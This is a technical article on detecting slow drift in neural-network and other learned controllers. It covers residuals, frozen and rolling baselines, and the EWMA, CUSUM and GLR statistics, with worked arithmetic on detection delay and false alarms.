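# Detecting slow drift in learned controllers by monitoring over several time scales

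## Why a single alarm limit misses slow drift

A learned controller is a control policy trained on data or by trial and error, rather than written by hand as rules. The policy is often a neural network, and it may steer a walking robot, keep a car a safe distance from the car ahead or trim a wind turbine. Engineers can rarely predict its failures by reading it. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models that run on robots, analysing the failures of such models depends heavily on testing, because their internal representations often relate only indirectly to the machine's physical state. Operators therefore run a monitor, a program that compares the controller's current behaviour with recorded normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

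A sudden fault, such as a snapped cable, reaches its full size within one or a few samples. Slow drift, such as bearing wear, grows over many samples, and for most of that time it is too small for any single sample to be likely to cross the limit. A monitor that checks one sample at a time therefore detects sudden faults well but often misses slow drift. Monitoring over several time scales is meant to catch both by computing statistics over short and long stretches of data at once.

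### The controller in its loop

Sensors measure the machine, the controller turns the measurements into a command, actuators such as motors and brakes carry the command out, and the machine's new state produces the next measurements. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, write this loop as two equations and a rule for the command:

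- x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + F·g(x(t)) + w(t)
- y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)
- u(t) = f(r(t), y(t))

Here x is the state of the machine, u the command, y the measurement, w an outside disturbance and v the sensor noise. The function g is the nonlinear part of the machine's physics. In Lan and colleagues' simulated car with adaptive cruise control, it is the square of the speed. The neural network f computes the command from a reference signal r and some or all of the measurements. An error in f changes the next state and therefore the next measurement, which goes back into f. This is why Lan and colleagues warn that deviations in the network propagate and accumulate around the loop.

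The matrices A, B, F and C are assumed to be known and constant. On a real machine their values change over months of use, and f may change too.

### What changes after deployment

The first source of drift is the sensors (C and v in the equations). *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* notes that sensor drift is intrinsic to the hardware in soft robots, which have flexible bodies. More ordinary sensors also drift as they lose their calibration.

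*Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) models three ways a robot arm's actuators can weaken under a frozen policy. Heat reduces the torque a motor can deliver, high current causes saturation and an uneven ripple in the torque, and voltage limits joint speed. Such weakening can begin as a drift and end as a sudden fault. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged robot that learns to walk on real hardware. When they stalled the joints of its cheaper version under a heavy load, one knee motor heated up for about half an hour, reached its 72 °C cutoff and shut down.

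The effect of a weakened joint depends on the policy. In the simulations in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a four-legged robot with five degraded joints lost stability under a standard policy but kept walking under a policy that received information on each joint's health.

The machine's body also wears. Lupu and colleagues found that their robot gradually ground holes into its feet as it learned. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick. The plastic gears in its first motors wore out, and later so did the joystick, which they traced to the robot's overly aggressive movements.

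They also measured how a tiny physical difference affects performance. They trained each policy for six hours on one robot, then tested it on that robot and on an identically built one. Scores were measurably lower on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept missing the ball by a small margin. Swapping robots is a sudden change rather than a gradual drift, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast wear builds up, but it does show that differences of this size are enough to lower scores.

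Surroundings change too, sometimes because of the machine. The Open Ant walked on a fibreboard floor, and its steps produced a fine dust that built up and changed the friction under its feet.

The policy itself can also change. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish execution, when new observations change the controller's next action but not its parameters, from training, which changes the parameters. A controller that keeps training after deployment can improve, as the joystick robot did when Javed and colleagues let it keep learning on the new body in two of the games. It can also get worse without an apparent physical cause. Lupu and colleagues saw occasional runs, in simulation and on the robot, in which performance fell almost to zero and later recovered, and they could not explain why.

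These changes can happen separately or together. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the coordination of people, AI systems and controllers, treats state, perception, decision, policy and actuation as layers that can each drift independently. It criticizes standard drift detectors for showing that something has changed but not where. Many of those detectors also need a steady supply of correct answers to count errors against, which a robot in the field seldom has.

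Tests before release are not enough, because wear, calibration drift, firmware updates and a changing environment can all invalidate earlier safety evidence, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). The survey recommends reassessing the system after a change to any safety-relevant component. Engineers know when a firmware update happens, but wear has no specific date to prompt a reassessment, and it can accumulate over the working life of several years that *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) envisages for humanoid robots.

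### What a monitor computes

Most monitors work on a residual, the difference between what the sensors measured and what a model of normal operation predicted. If the model predicts that a joint will reach 30.0 degrees and the joint reaches 30.2, the residual is 0.2 degrees. The baseline is a record of the residual, or of another monitored signal, during normal operation. It gives an average, usually near zero, and a standard deviation, written as sigma (σ).

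The alarm limit is the value of the monitoring statistic above which the monitor raises an alarm. In the simplest case, the statistic is the size of the latest residual. Factories have used similar limits for generations on control charts, which plot a quality measurement against an upper and a lower line. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, gives 3 sigma on either side of the average as the usual choice in the United States. It also describes the underlying level of risk as arbitrary, because the placement of the lines depends on how many needless searches for a cause the people in charge will accept.

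Two numbers describe how well an alarm limit performs. The false-alarm interval, which statisticians call the in-control average run length, is the average number of samples between alarms when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the first alarm after it. For independent samples, both follow from the chance that one sample crosses the limit, as *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, explains. If that chance is α when nothing is wrong, the false-alarm interval is 1/α samples. If a sample taken during a lasting fault has probability β of staying within the limit, the average delay is 1/(1−β) samples.

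A monitor can also compute its statistic over a window of recent samples. The length of the window is the statistic's time scale. A limit on single samples uses a window of length one.

### The arithmetic of one limit

In this example, the residual is independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of sigma, sampled once a second. The operator accepts one false alarm per million samples, or one every 11.6 days. The mean may jump by 6 sigma in a sudden fault or move by 0.001 sigma a second in a slow drift.

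*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) models a changing fault in a drone as f(k+1) = f(k) + Δ(k), where the size of each step Δ(k) has an upper bound. Most fault-estimation methods set Δ to zero, which suits abrupt failures but may describe gradual degradation poorly. The drift in the example is a simple case of this model in which every step equals 0.001 sigma.

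Alarm limits at ±L sigma give a false alarm with probability 2·(1 − Φ(L)) per sample, where Φ(L) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below L. For a false alarm probability of one in a million per sample, L is 4.89.

The alarm detects the jump quickly. Once the residual averages 6 sigma, each sample has an 87% chance of exceeding the 4.89 sigma limit, so the average delay is 1/0.87, or about 1.15 samples.

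During the drift, each sample is more likely than the last to raise an alarm. After t seconds the average is 0.001·t, and the next sample crosses the upper limit with probability 1 − Φ(4.89 − 0.001·t). The probability that there has been no alarm yet is the product of the probabilities that each sample so far raised none.

| Seconds since onset | Shift of the average | Chance that the next sample crosses the limit | Chance that an alarm has already come |
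|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 sigma | 1 in 180,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 sigma | 1 in 20,000 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 sigma | 1 in 2,900 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 sigma | 1 in 520 | 43% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 sigma | 1 in 120 | 94% |

Half of runs produce an alarm within roughly 2,060 seconds (34 minutes), by which time the average has moved by about 2.1 sigma. One run in ten produces an alarm before about 1,540 seconds, and one in ten still has not produced one after about 2,440 seconds.

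Published figures provide a check on this calculation. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) gives delays for several kinds of chart when the average moves in a straight line. Knoth reprints the numbers in *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl*, a help page for statistical software. With a limit of 3.069 sigma on single samples and a drift of 0.01 sigma per sample, the average delay is 96 samples, and the product of chances described above also gives 96. At a little over half that drift rate, the delay grows to 137 samples.

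Lowering the limit to 3 sigma causes many more false alarms, and the extra alarms do little to distinguish drift from normal operation. At 3 sigma, α is 0.0027, and false alarms come every 370 samples on average, the figure that *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) gives for the standard chart. At one sample a second, that is about 233 false alarms a day. The median wait for an alarm is 256 samples with nothing wrong and about 235 with the drift under way, so nearly all the alarms in the first minutes of drift would have come anyway.

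A single limit is also poor at detecting small shifts that stay constant. *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps* (2010) describes single-sample charts as weak for shifts of 0.1 to 0.25 sigma. The formula for the delay supports this, since it gives an average of 281 samples before a 3-sigma limit raises an alarm under a lasting shift of 0.25 sigma, compared with 370 when there is no shift.

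So designers tend to keep limits high and accept that they may miss slow drift. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used drone autopilots, have built-in checks on sensors and actuators. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes these checks as intentionally conservative, because they must not raise false alarms in normal flight. This makes them less sensitive to early signs of degradation.

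### What a longer window gains and loses

Evidence of drift appears in the data long before the alarm. At 1,000 seconds in the example, 84% of new samples lie above the baseline average, compared with the half expected without drift. A limit on single samples makes no use of this imbalance. Similarly, NIST says that if the first 25 of 30 points on a control chart fall above the centre line and the last five fall below it, something may well be wrong even though no point has crossed a limit.

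Averaging uses that evidence. The average of n independent samples has a standard deviation of sigma divided by the square root of n, so averaging 100 samples reduces the noise to 0.1 sigma. A limit set at the same multiple of the noise is then 0.49 sigma instead of 4.89 sigma, and the drift moves the average that far in about nine minutes instead of thirty-four.

Averaging delays the detection of a sudden jump. Each sample after a 6-sigma jump raises a 100-sample average by only 0.06 sigma, so the average needs eight or nine samples to reach a limit that a single sample would have crossed at once. With a window of 10,000 samples, the same jump takes about 80 seconds to show. That delay is acceptable for a turbine blade that slowly loses efficiency, but a walking robot will have fallen by then.

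Calculations for real charts show the same trade-off. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives older samples geometrically smaller weight, and its designer chooses how quickly the weights fall. Knoth's *xDewma.arl* reprints delays from a 1991 paper by F. F. Gan for three EWMA charts, each with a false-alarm interval of 500 samples. Under a drift of 0.001 sigma per sample, the chart with the shortest memory took 289 samples on average to raise an alarm, and the one with the longest memory took 185. Under a drift of 3 sigma per sample, the shortest memory was faster, taking 2.6 samples against 3.4 for the longest. These delays are far shorter than 2,060 seconds mainly because the charts are allowed to raise false alarms two thousand times as often.

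Using past samples as well as the current one helps most when the change is small. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compared an EWMA chart with a single-sample chart. When noise was moderate to large, the EWMA chart detected upward shifts of 1 to 5% in the monitored ratio with roughly 15 to 40% less delay. For shifts of 10% or more, the two charts were essentially equal, and both raised an alarm within one or two inspections.

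Other statistics, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) and the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR), accumulate evidence differently, but using them still means dividing a limited number of allowed false alarms between fast and slow changes. No single window length is best when an operator doesn't know whether the next fault will be fast or slow, which is a reason to run several windows side by side.

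## Choosing the signals to watch and recording a baseline

A longer window helps only if the drift appears in the signal that the monitor averages. Drift often does not show in the tracking error, the most obvious signal, because the controller acts to keep that error small. Designers therefore need to monitor several signals and record how they behave together in normal operation.

### What each signal reveals

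Tracking error is the difference between the reference value and the sensor's reading. It needs no model and relates directly to performance. However, it may show drift late, because it can stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate.

Control effort, the size of the commands, can change much earlier. It rises when a motor weakens or friction grows, but also when a healthy machine carries a heavier load. A total over all actuators can also hide changes in individual ones. The health-conditioned policy in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* sends weaker commands to degraded joints and shifts the work to the others, so a monitor should record each joint separately. Effort can also fall after a fault, so the monitor needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources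 Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a paper on power inverters, describes a fault-tolerant design that reduces its commands once it detects a weakened actuator, to keep the actuator from saturating.

A physical model relates commands to measurements. Lan and colleagues use one to compute lower and upper bounds on the machine's state at every step, given known bounds on noise and disturbance. Readings inconsistent with these bounds indicate a fault. Drift that stays inside the bounds goes unnoticed, so the researchers tighten them by solving an optimisation problem for the network's output instead of using a quicker approximation that ignores the coupling between neurons. A physical model can also be wrong, and its errors look much like drift in the machine.

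Where nobody can write down the equations, a model learned from data can supply the prediction. A world model, for example, predicts how a robot's state will respond to its actions. Its prediction error rises when the robot changes, and also when a healthy robot does something that the training data lacked. (Tests of this signal come later.)

A monitor can check for that second possibility directly by measuring how far the controller's inputs lie from its training data. Lan and colleagues cite a monitor that tracks this distance, along with position on the runway, for an aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network. But familiar inputs don't guarantee correct behaviour. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on classifiers that keep learning, points out that input monitors cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers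 if the inputs stay the same.

The margin to a safety boundary is the distance between the machine's state and the edge of the region where it is safe. It shows how urgent a problem is, but not what caused it. In Lan and colleagues' method, the state is certainly safe if the whole interval between the bounds on the state lies in the safe region. If part of the interval lies outside, the state may be unsafe or the bounds may be too wide.

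Some machines also report motor temperature, current and voltage. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* treats these readings as a complement to methods that infer hidden changes from the robot's past motion. Relating a rise in motor temperature to a change in the robot's motion still requires a model.

### How feedback hides drift

Take a heating system that should hold a room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. Each unit of command warms the room by one degree, so the normal command is 20. An integral controller adds a fraction of the latest error to its command at every step:

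u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.1·(20 − y(t))

Here y is the thermometer reading, equal to the true temperature plus a bias. Suppose the bias grows by 0.001 °C per sample and the room settles within one sample. Each step removes a tenth of the error and the growing bias adds 0.001 °C, so the reading settles 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 °C above the reference. After 2,000 samples the thermometer reads 20.01 °C, but the room is at 18.01 °C. If the bias then stops growing, the measured error returns to zero, but the room stays 2 °C too cold.

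The command has fallen from 20 to 18. A rise in the outdoor temperature from 0 to 2 °C would have had the same effect, so the command is informative only if the outdoor temperature is also known.

Suppose a pump should deliver 100 litres a minute and normally needs a command of 100. If it loses 20% of its strength, each unit of command delivers 0.8 litres a minute, so the controller raises the command to 100/0.8 = 125. The flow stays at 100 litres a minute, but the pump has less reserve. With a maximum command of 150, it can now deliver at most 120 litres a minute instead of 150. When demand rises to 130, the flow falls short at once, although the wear may have built up over months.

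A flow meter that reads 20% low produces the same reading and command, but the true flow is 25% too high.

| | Thermometer reads 2 °C high | Pump is 20% weaker | Flow meter reads 20% low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tracking error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Command | 18 instead of 20 | 125 instead of 100 | 125 instead of 100 |
| Reading minus the model's prediction from the command | +2 °C | −25 litres/min | −25 litres/min |
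| True output | 18 °C instead of 20 °C | 100 litres/min, as intended | 125 litres/min instead of 100 |

The residual reveals all three faults but cannot distinguish the weak pump from the faulty meter. A second flow meter outside the loop can, since it would show 100 if the pump is weak and 125 if the first meter is faulty. It must not share the first meter's calibration or sources of error.

The residual also depends on how far ahead the model predicts without a new reading. Suppose, more realistically, that the room closes only 1% of the gap to its final temperature at each sample. A model that restarts from each biased reading of 20 °C predicts 19.98 °C for the next one, so the residual is only 0.02 °C even though the sensor is off by 2 °C. If the model runs for 100 samples on the commands alone, the residual grows to about 1.27 °C. Longer predictions also accumulate the model's own errors,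 so the baseline has to use the same prediction length as the monitoring.

Related sensors can partly replace a missing duplicate. Chahine and colleagues studied biased sensors in heating and ventilation loops, where the loop drives the faulty reading back to its setpoint and the fault reappears as disagreement among related sensors. They trained models on fault-free data to predict each temperature from the others. On a benchmark from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the area under the curve (the chance that a faulty case scores higher than a normal one) was 0.9992 for a supply-air sensor reading 2 °C high. They distinguished sensor faults from mechanical ones by comparing the commanded and actual positions of actuators. They report results for offsets of 2 and 4 °C, which are much larger than the first tenths of a degree of a slow drift.

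Control effort and tracking error can also serve as a pair. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues, in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, simulated a linear system under a conventional controller and added a growing drift to its measured output. The tracking error hardly changed, while the command climbed steadily. They then summed the squared command over each window to get an effort, E, computed an error score, J, for the same window, and fitted a straight line to 100 seconds of normal operation:

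J = 0.175 + 0.0000126·E

The line explained about 92% of the variation in J. The residual is a new window's distance from this line. Under small drift, a CUSUM on the residual raised an alarm after about 40 seconds. Stronger drift shifted the line but left its slope essentially unchanged.

The method needs a reference that keeps changing. When the reference is constant, all windows cluster around one point and the slope becomes hard to estimate. This is a serious restriction for a machine that holds one setpoint for days. Baldo and colleagues simulated a controller that was not learned, and they have yet to extend the approach to nonlinear systems and industrial data.

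Together, these cases call for recording the reference, the measured output, every actuator's command and the load or outside conditions, plus at least one measurement that the controller doesn't use. *A Particle Filtering-based Framework for Real-time Fault Diagnosis of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly keeps its fault detector separate from the control system of a simulated hovercraft, so that the controller's compensation masks less of the fault. Recording these signals together also helps find the cause of an alarm. For example, *AURORA* (2025), which automatically redesigns controllers, attributes poor tracking to the controller if its model of the machine is still accurate.

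### When adaptation erases the evidence

A controller that keeps learning can remove even the signs that ordinary feedback leaves behind. The clearest measurements of this effect come from classifiers. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each tree updates its leaves, the end points that hold its answers, as correct answers arrive, and the forest replaces trees that its internal detectors judge out of date. An external monitor accumulates the forest's errors:

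S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − p₀ − δ)

Here e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a small tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches the alarm limit λ.

If the error rate jumps by Δ and stays there, S grows by about Δ − δ per answer and reaches the limit after roughly λ/(Δ − δ) answers. With Δ = 0.33, δ = 0.01 and λ = 50, that takes about 156 answers. But if the forest recovers after W answers, S stops growing and begins to fall. Minato and colleagues prove that the monitor misses the change with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

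λ ≥ s₀ + (Δ − δ)·W + √((W/2)·ln(W/ε))

where s₀ is the value of S at the onset. The middle term is the evidence that accumulates on average before recovery, and the square root allows for luck. For a recovery within 50 answers, a starting value of zero and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 29. A limit of 50 would then miss the change at least 95% of the time.

In their experiments on synthetic data, a limit of 50 caught fewer than 1% of abrupt changes, whatever their size. A limit of 25 missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 0.11, 8% of changes near 0.33, and 96% of changes at 0.50. The largest changes were harder to detect because the forest adapted to them faster. A limit of 8 worked for changes above 0.15 but caused many false alarms once the data contained noise.

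To find out what erased the evidence of change, Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the adaptation switched off. Leaf updates accounted for 98.6% of the removed error and the first tree replacement for only 0.71%, but tree replacement still reduced detection. At a limit of 50 and a jump of 0.33, the monitor caught 49 of 100 changes with replacement blocked, 18 with one replacement allowed, and none with the full forest.

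A different monitor avoids this failure. On simulated financial series, a cumulative monitor detected none of 1,080 changes in the adaptive forest's error rate, while ADWIN, which compares the averages of two parts of a sliding window, detected 1,063. However, windowed tests lose power when the burst of errors is short compared with the window. Another remedy is to stop the forest from adapting. The cumulative monitor then detected 913 changes, but on the most severe synthetic shift, a non-adaptive forest ended up about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive one.

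The same mechanism applies to controllers, although the numbers do not carry over. Any cumulative monitor can miss a change if adaptation removes the error before the sum reaches its limit. The formula suggests that slow drift is even harder to detect, because the sum has no upward trend if adaptation keeps the excess error below δ throughout. However, the proof concerns right-or-wrong answers, while a controller's residual is continuous and usually correlated, with no correct answer supplied after each step. The controlled experiments used abrupt changes and tree ensembles. Minato and colleagues leave neural networks, which learn differently, to future work.

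In controllers, some of the evidence of drift that is missing from other signals appears in the quantities that adapt. The drone controller in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* estimates each fault and cancels it, so the estimate is the signal to monitor. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a corrective controller to a frozen policy. Its corrections start when performance stays poor and fade after the fault ends, so their size indicates how much correction the policy needs.

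Estimates of a component's health need a baseline too. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (2025) estimates the health of the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. In two simulated scenarios the estimates came very close to the true values, but in another they were less accurate for the healthy wheels, possibly because the design left out some disturbances.

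A model can also adapt without erasing all the evidence of drift. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model with a fast correction, which loses half its strength in about three steps, and a slow one, which persists. The one-step predictions that the model checks against measurements leave out the slow correction, so a lasting error keeps accumulating in it. However, the model resets both corrections before each new stretch of data, so an operator looking for drift over weeks would have to log the slow correction before each reset.

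A frozen copy of the learned model, running alongside the adaptive one, is another fixed point of comparison. Because the copy does not control anything, its loss of accuracy does not affect the system's performance. For a learned controller, the monitor can compare the commands that the old and new versions would give for the same inputs. This comparison reveals changes in the policy but not wear in the machine.

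### Recording a baseline

Recording should begin with a check of the sensors against an independent instrument, since a baseline recorded with a biased thermometer would include the bias as normal. All signals also need a common clock. *TRACE* notes that commands, sensor readings and failures are usually kept in separate logs that rarely line up in time. If the commands are a few samples out of step with the readings, every fast manoeuvre produces a false residual.

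A single average seldom describes a machine in all its operating modes. A robot arm behaves differently when it carries a load, and a building's heating system differs from its cooling system. *Combining knowledge and historical data for system-level fault diagnosis of HVAC systems* builds a separate diagnostic model for each operating mode. This approach requires enough data from every mode, and collecting a usable baseline for a rare mode may take months.

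Seasonal changes also affect the baseline of any system exposed to the weather. A baseline recorded in January is a poor reference for July unless the model includes outdoor temperature, and even then a model fitted only to winter data has to extrapolate to summer conditions. Warm-up needs separate treatment because friction changes as motors and gearboxes heat up. Engineers can discard the first minutes after each start or treat them as a separate operating mode, as long as the live monitor follows the same rule.

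The longest window determines how much data to record. Suppose the baseline and the monitoring window each contain 10,000 independent samples, so each average has a standard error (the standard deviation of an average) of 0.01 sigma, and the alarm limit is 0.0489 sigma, chosen for one false alarm in a million windows. If the baseline average is off by two standard errors, about one window in 520 will cross the limit even though nothing has drifted. The error is permanent because every later window is compared with the same baseline average.

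With a baseline of a million samples, an error of two standard errors in the baseline mean is only 0.002 sigma, which raises the false-alarm rate to only about 1.5 in a million. Collecting that many samples at one per second takes 11.6 days in each operating mode. A baseline a hundred times as long as the longest window is therefore a reasonable starting point, though correlated noise, which a later section covers, requires a longer baseline.

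### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline keeps the original standard of comparison, but it becomes outdated as the system changes. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control systems, treats gradual pump wear as an expected operating condition rather than a fault. A monitor with a frozen baseline would eventually raise alarms about such wear even if the plant could run safely for years.

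*BALLAST* proposes refreshing its software model of the plant on recent logs, and estimates but has not measured that this would take two to four days. Its wear experiment does not show how a monitor would respond to real wear, because the experiment changed the actuators only in the software model, not in the simulated plant.

A rolling baseline updates itself continuously, for example by averaging the last N samples. This removes seasonal change and harmless ageing, but it absorbs slow drift in the same way. If the signal rises by c per sample, the average of the last N samples lies (N − 1)/2 samples behind it, and the gap between them stays at

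c·(N − 1)/2

however far the signal has moved. The table applies this to the drift of 0.001 sigma a second from the earlier example, with a rolling average of 1,000 samples.

| Seconds since onset | Gap from frozen baseline | Gap from rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 sigma | 0.38 sigma |
| 1,000 | 1 sigma | 0.5 sigma |
| 5,000 | 5 sigma | 0.5 sigma |
| 20,000 | 20 sigma | 0.5 sigma |

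When the gap between the signal and its rolling average is 0.5 sigma, the earlier single-sample limit of 4.89 sigma takes about 50 hours on average to trigger an alarm. By then, the signal has moved 180 sigma. A longer rolling average widens the gap, but for any length N and limit L, the mean gap stays below L if the signal drifts more slowly than 2L/(N − 1) per sample.

Users may not notice whether their software compares new data with a fixed reference or a running average. Minato and colleagues built their own cumulative monitor with a fixed error rate as its reference, whereas the version in River, a widely available Python library, uses a running average.

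Engineers can use a rolling baseline to detect sudden faults together with a frozen one to detect slow drift. They should replace the frozen baseline only at recorded events, such as a repair or an approved refresh, and should keep the old one. Refreshing a model on recent logs acts like a rolling baseline that moves in large steps. Each refresh may look harmless compared with the last, but the changes can add up, so the new baseline also has to stay within a fixed distance of the original.

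## Statistics for one time scale, and how long they take

Once the baseline is frozen, a monitor receives one residual per sample and combines the residuals into a statistic that it compares with an alarm limit. Four common statistics are the moving average, the EWMA, the CUSUM and the GLR. In the formulas below, x(t) is the residual at sample t after subtracting the baseline average and dividing by sigma, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when nothing is wrong. The formulas assume that samples are independent, but a later section drops this assumption.

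### Four statistics on five residuals

A moving average over n samples is

M(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−n+1)]/n

The monitor updates the moving average M by adding the newest sample and dropping the oldest: M(t) = M(t−1) + [x(t) − x(t−n)]/n. The window length n is the tuning parameter. Since the standard deviation of M is 1/√n, the monitor raises an alarm when √n·M goes beyond ±z.

An EWMA needs only its own previous value:

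E(t) = (1 − λ)·E(t−1) + λ·x(t)

The smoothing constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and a sample j steps old has weight λ(1 − λ)^j. In the long run the standard deviation of E is √(λ/(2 − λ)), the same as for a moving average of (2 − λ)/λ samples. So λ = 0.2 smooths the noise as much as a window of 9 samples, and λ = 0.01 as much as a window of 199.

The CUSUM adds up the part of each residual that exceeds an allowance k:

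C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The cumulative sum test raises an alarm when its sum C exceeds a limit h. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give k as half the jump that the designer wants to catch. The sum is reset to zero whenever it becomes negative. Otherwise, months of normal operation would build up a large negative sum, which a drift would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm. The reset discards nothing useful, because a negative sum only means that recent data look normal. This formula detects upward changes, and a second sum on −x(t) detects downward ones.

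The GLR tries every possible onset. For a jump of unknown size, it is

G(t) = the largest value, over all m, of [x(t) + … + x(t−m+1)]²/(2m)

The m that gives the maximum is an estimate of how long ago the jump happened, and the average of the last m residuals is an estimate of its size. The designer sets only the alarm limit and how far back to search.

The table shows all four statistics for the same five residuals, with n = 3, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.5. The EWMA and the CUSUM start at zero.

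| Sample | Residual | Moving average | EWMA | CUSUM | GLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | – | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.6 | – | −0.06 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 2.1 | 2.16 |

At the fifth sample, the moving average is (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.6)/3 = 1.2. The EWMA is 0.8·0.316 + 0.2·1.6 = 0.57, and the CUSUM is 1.0 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.1. The GLR compares five possible onsets. The last residual gives 1.6²/2 = 1.28, the last two give 2.4²/4 = 1.44, the last three give 3.6²/6 = 2.16, the last four give 1.13, and all five give 1.16. The largest value comes from the last three, so the best explanation is a jump of 1.2 sigma at sample 3.

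Five residuals like these are no cause for alarm. With a limit of 5.62, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 1,730 samples, according to figures reprinted in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*.

A version of the GLR for ramps replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) multiply the first residual after an assumed onset by 1, the second by 2 and so on. The statistic is W²/(2A), where W is the weighted sum and A = 1² + 2² + … + m². For an onset at sample 3, W = 1·1.2 + 2·0.8 + 3·1.6 = 7.6 and A = 14, which gives 57.76/28 = 2.06, again the largest of the five values. The estimated slope is W/A = 0.54 sigma per sample. When a new residual arrives, the monitor adds it to each W with the next higher weight, so each possible onset takes one multiplication and one addition per sample.

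Differencing simplifies a ramp, because the change from one sample to the next has a constant mean equal to the slope, but it also doubles the variance of the noise. When Cao and colleagues differenced simulated readings from a deteriorating aircraft engine, a clear trend became almost invisible.

### What is proved about the CUSUM

The CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, has the strongest theoretical backing of the four. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reviews this theory. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed scoring a detector by its worst average delay over all possible times of change and all possible data before the change. He proved that, to first order, no detector with the same false-alarm interval scores better than the CUSUM as that interval grows. In 1986 George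 Moustakides proved that this holds exactly for every false-alarm interval above one sample.

The proof assumes independent samples with one known distribution before the change and another known distribution from the change onwards. For normal noise and a jump of d sigma, each sample's evidence for the change (the logarithm of its likelihood ratio) is

d·x(t) − d²/2 = d·(x(t) − d/2)

This is why k is half the jump. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is optimal for a jump of exactly 1 sigma.

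The best statistic depends on how detection delay is scored. If the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay. It adds up the likelihood ratios of all possible onsets, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. In Moustakides and colleagues' calculations for normally distributed data, the two differed significantly only for small changes.

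A ramp violates the assumption of a single distribution after the change, since the mean is s one sample after the onset, 2s after two samples, and so on. It also breaks the CUSUM's update rule. After a jump, each new sample adds the same evidence for every possible onset, so one running sum can track the best candidate. But the evidence from a sample on a ramp depends on how long ago the drift began, so a monitor would need a separate sum for each possible onset even if the slope were known, which it normally isn't.

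### The delay after a jump

A simple argument gives the approximate delay of a well-tuned detector. After a jump of d sigma, the average value of x is d, so each sample adds d·d − d²/2 = d²/2 to the evidence on average. An alarm limit of ln(g) on the total evidence is enough to guarantee a false-alarm interval of at least g samples. The average evidence reaches that limit after n samples, where n·d²/2 = ln(g), so

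n = 2·ln(g)/d²

In the running example, g is one million, so ln(g) is 13.8. A lasting jump of 1 sigma takes about 28 samples to detect, and one of 0.25 sigma takes about 442.

This formula is first-order, so its relative error vanishes only as g grows without limit. James Lucas and Michael Saccucci published exact calculations for EWMA charts in 1990, and Knoth (2025) reprints them in *Statistical Process Control*, a software manual. The false-alarm interval is 500 samples.

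| Jump | First-order formula | EWMA, λ = 0.03 | EWMA, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 sigma | 199 | 76.7 | 255 |
| 0.5 sigma | 50 | 29.3 | 88.8 |
| 1 sigma | 12.4 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| 2 sigma | 3.1 | 5.99 | 3.63 |
| 3 sigma | 1.4 | 4.03 | 1.93 |

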